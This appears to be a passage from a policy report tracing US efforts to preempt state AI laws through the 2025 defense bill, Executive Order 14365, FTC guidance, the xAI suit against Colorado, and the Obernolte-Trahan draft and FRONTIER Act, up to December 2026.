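The provision was never in the bill, so strictly speaking nobody removed it. The House and the Senate had each passed a version of the NDAA without preemption, and Scalise and the White House were trying to get negotiators to add it to the final text. On 25 November, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) still described a ban that lawmakers "may attempt to insert".

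The House Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on the night of Sunday 7 December. It was a few days late because the two chambers were still settling key provisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the text did not preempt state AI laws. Negotiators also left out several other technology measures, including the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers sell to US companies before selling abroad.

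The Washington Stand wrongly reported on 4 December that the provision had "appeared in the NDAA" and that the Senate had approved the bill that Tuesday. Negotiators had not yet released a final text, and the Senate did not vote on it for another two weeks. Other accounts, including the Washington Examiner's report on DeSantis, describe the proposal as a ten-year moratorium, which was the length of the original summer version. ARI noted in November that nobody had released the new measure's text, scope or length. On 4 December, after Scalise had given up, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still found it unclear what the text would have been.

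NetChoice commented on the final text on 8 December, in the press release praising the funding for the PROTECT Our Children Act. It said the Justice Department had fallen out of compliance with that law, partly because it lacked funds, and cited a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The funding was part of the Digital Safety Shield, NetChoice's plan for protecting children online. NetChoice did not mention preemption in the release and gave no reason for omitting it.

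The House passed the bill on 10 December by 312 votes to 112. The Senate approved it by 77 votes to 20 on 17 December, a date also given in WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). At least 24 of the 77 votes came from outside the Republican Party, so Republicans could not have reached 60 alone. Trump signed the bill on 18 December, a week after signing his executive order on state AI laws.

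The new law contains a good deal about AI, but most of it concerns the military and China. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes the main provisions:

- Section 1533 requires the Defense Department to create a framework for testing its major AI systems.
- Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior defense officials to forecast AI development and plan for artificial general intelligence.
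- Sections 1512 and 1513 require a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI and security standards for its AI contractors.
- Section 1532 bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek across the department.
- The COINS Act, which Congress passed as part of the bill, restricts American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies linked to China.

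## The executive order and separate bills that followed

The draft executive order that circulated in November 2025, during the defense bill campaign, would have set up a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws. It would also have put those states' broadband funding at risk. Fox News reported that Trump had "not taken action on the order". He may have wanted to give Congress a chance first, because a statute could do much more than an order.

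Early on 8 December, hours after the defense bill's text came out without preemption, Trump announced on Truth Social that he would sign an order that week to create "one rulebook" for AI, StateScoop reported. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

### What the order does

The order directs the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to review existing state laws and identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws lose access to BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid to build its broadband networks. Senator Ted Cruz had tried to use broadband money in a similar way in the budget bill, but that plan needed a vote in Congress.

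The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company deceives its customers if a state makes it change a model's accurate answers. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Trump also asked his advisers to recommend a federal law to Congress.

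The order criticized Colorado's AI Act in particular, suggesting that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. California had more laws at risk. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

NetChoice praised the order the day Trump signed it. In *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork With New Executive Order*, Patrick Hedger said NetChoice looked forward to working with the White House and Congress on "nationwide standards and a clear rulebook". He also welcomed the order's focus on the First Amendment and offered to help the administration defend it, as NetChoice has done in its own lawsuits.

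The press release overstated the order's effect by saying it "would preempt" burdensome state rules while Congress worked on a national law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws. An executive order directs the executive branch and can displace state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Congress had just declined, for the second time that year, to preempt state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has made a similar objection to each federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

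Colorado's Act therefore survived the order. Legislators had postponed its duties to 30 June 2026, but only Congress, a court or the legislature itself could cancel them. The order could still lead state legislators to weaken or drop a bill if they expected a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, even if they thought the state would win in court.

### The Colorado lawsuit and the FTC's guidance

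xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a NetChoice member, sued Colorado over the Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. xAI objected that the Act exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and argued that the state was banning only the discrimination it disagreed with.

The Justice Department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech and equal treatment. It did not argue that federal law preempted the Act. That was probably sensible, since Congress had passed no AI statute that clearly conflicted with the Act. But a constitutional ruling against Colorado's rules on discrimination would have little effect on another state's law on a subject such as safety testing. The government would have to find a separate legal flaw in each law, much as NetChoice does in its own suits.

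The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. In its comment on 31 July, NetChoice supported the statement's aim but pointed out the missing preemption argument, telling the agency that "non-binding guidance cannot substitute for true legal preemption". NetChoice noted that the statement would not have the force of law and that the section of the FTC Act banning deceptive practices does not expressly preempt state law. It also noted that judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of how far its powers reach, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

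NetChoice worried that the guidance could even leave companies worse off. If a state requires a chatbot developer to adjust certain answers and the FTC considers those adjustments deceptive, the developer risks a federal case by obeying the state. If it follows the FTC instead, the state can still sue, and the guidance gives it no defense. NetChoice therefore asked for a safe harbor, or protection from FTC enforcement, for companies that comply in good faith with state law. Although NetChoice wanted those state laws gone, the safe harbor would help companies while the laws remained in force.

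NetChoice mainly asked the FTC to use its power to report to Congress. It wanted the report to propose a federal standard and recommend an express preemption clause stating which state laws it displaced. Seven months after applauding the order, the association was saying that the order's approach could not succeed without a statute.

### Back to Congress

NetChoice had gone back to Congress well before that, on 28 January 2026, when Amy Bos signed a coalition letter on its behalf. The letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations Specific to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. More than 40 organizations signed it, including the Consumer Technology Association and Build American AI, whose executive director was Nathan Leamer.

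In the letter, the signers asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws while it developed a national framework, without specifying which laws or for how long. They wrote that AI would not be unregulated in the meantime because existing laws would still apply. NetChoice had taken a similar position during the budget fight, and the letter shows that it would still accept a pause on state laws before any federal rules existed. Many of the Republicans and Democrats who had resisted the defense bill provision objected to pausing state laws first.

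On 20 March, the White House sent Congress its own proposal, a four-page framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). States could still enforce laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. They would also still control data center zoning and their own use of AI.

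Those exceptions answered some of the complaints from the previous year, but the phrase "undue burdens" was open to interpretation. A company might call a chatbot law an undue burden even if the state considered it child protection. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the framework "a hollow document" and said its only binding provision was preemption. The same day, Democrats in both chambers introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

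In NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, Hedger called the framework "a positive step forward" but warned that on age assurance, which means checking how old a user is, "the devil is in the details". Hedger said NetChoice's lawsuits in Arkansas, California and Ohio should guide Congress on age assurance. NetChoice wanted a federal law to override state AI rules, but if that law also required age checks everywhere, it would impose nationally what NetChoice had been fighting in court.

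By June the White House was discussing that kind of exchange with senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) described a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, was leading work on the text. This was partly consistent with her earlier position, because the package included the kind of federal protections she had wanted Congress to pass first.

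It is unclear whether NetChoice would have accepted the trade. It opposed the KIDS Act, a separate package of 14 children's online safety bills that the House passed that month. In NetChoice's statement on the vote, Zach Lilly predicted that the act would face the same First Amendment challenges as similar laws. The House had left preemption of state AI laws out of the package, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, so NetChoice would have received nothing on AI in return for the new obligations.

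### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The House's budget-bill moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered the use of AI as well as its development.

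The draft exempted state laws on deploying, distributing or using AI, and general laws that do not target AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A Colorado employer that used AI to screen job applicants would still have had to follow the state's rules on hiring software, but the company that built the underlying model might have been exempt from some of those rules. Lawyers would probably have argued over where development ends and deployment begins, especially when a business adapts someone else's model for its own product.

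Unlike the moratorium, the draft also put federal duties on AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover how a developer protects its models from theft, responds to safety incidents and deals with models that might evade human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

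Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. California would have got less in return for losing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and which her office listed only as preempted. The draft therefore combined a federal standard with a shorter, narrower moratorium.

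NetChoice called the draft "a great start" and especially praised it for creating a federal standard. Hedger also liked that it punished people who misuse AI instead of holding developers liable for the misuse. He objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he said could expose trade secrets. His response was clearer than his October 2025 comment about what NetChoice would accept in a federal law, and outside audits were evidently an obstacle to its support.

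The draft was still much narrower than what the association had sought the year before. Most of the AI laws that states adopted in 2025 put no requirements on developers, so a bar on regulating development would have left most state AI laws in force.

Even so, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption "a generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Some industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

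### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced systems. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

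On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that changes the clause to "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that state laws would survive if they protect people more than the federal bill does. California's attorney general had asked for such a floor a year earlier. A floor falls well short of the uniform national standard NetChoice had requested in its July comment to the FTC.

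There is no public sign that anyone has tried to put preemption in the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. The House passed its version in July. None of the first 57 proposed amendments listed on the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) page for that bill concerned state AI laws. In the Senate, the main AI proposals lobbyists and reporters were watching would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to the Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

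These records cannot rule out a late attempt, because the 2025 provision was never in the House or Senate bill and became public only in November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent in October while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions, is better evidence. The Chamber had campaigned for preemption, but none of the six groups of provisions it singled out for support dealt with state AI laws. If either version had included preemption, the Chamber would probably have mentioned it.

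Congress has still not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, and states have continued to write them. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade group, asked him to veto it. The FRONTIER Act will expire unless Congress passes it before January 2027, when a new Congress meets with a Democratic majority in the House.
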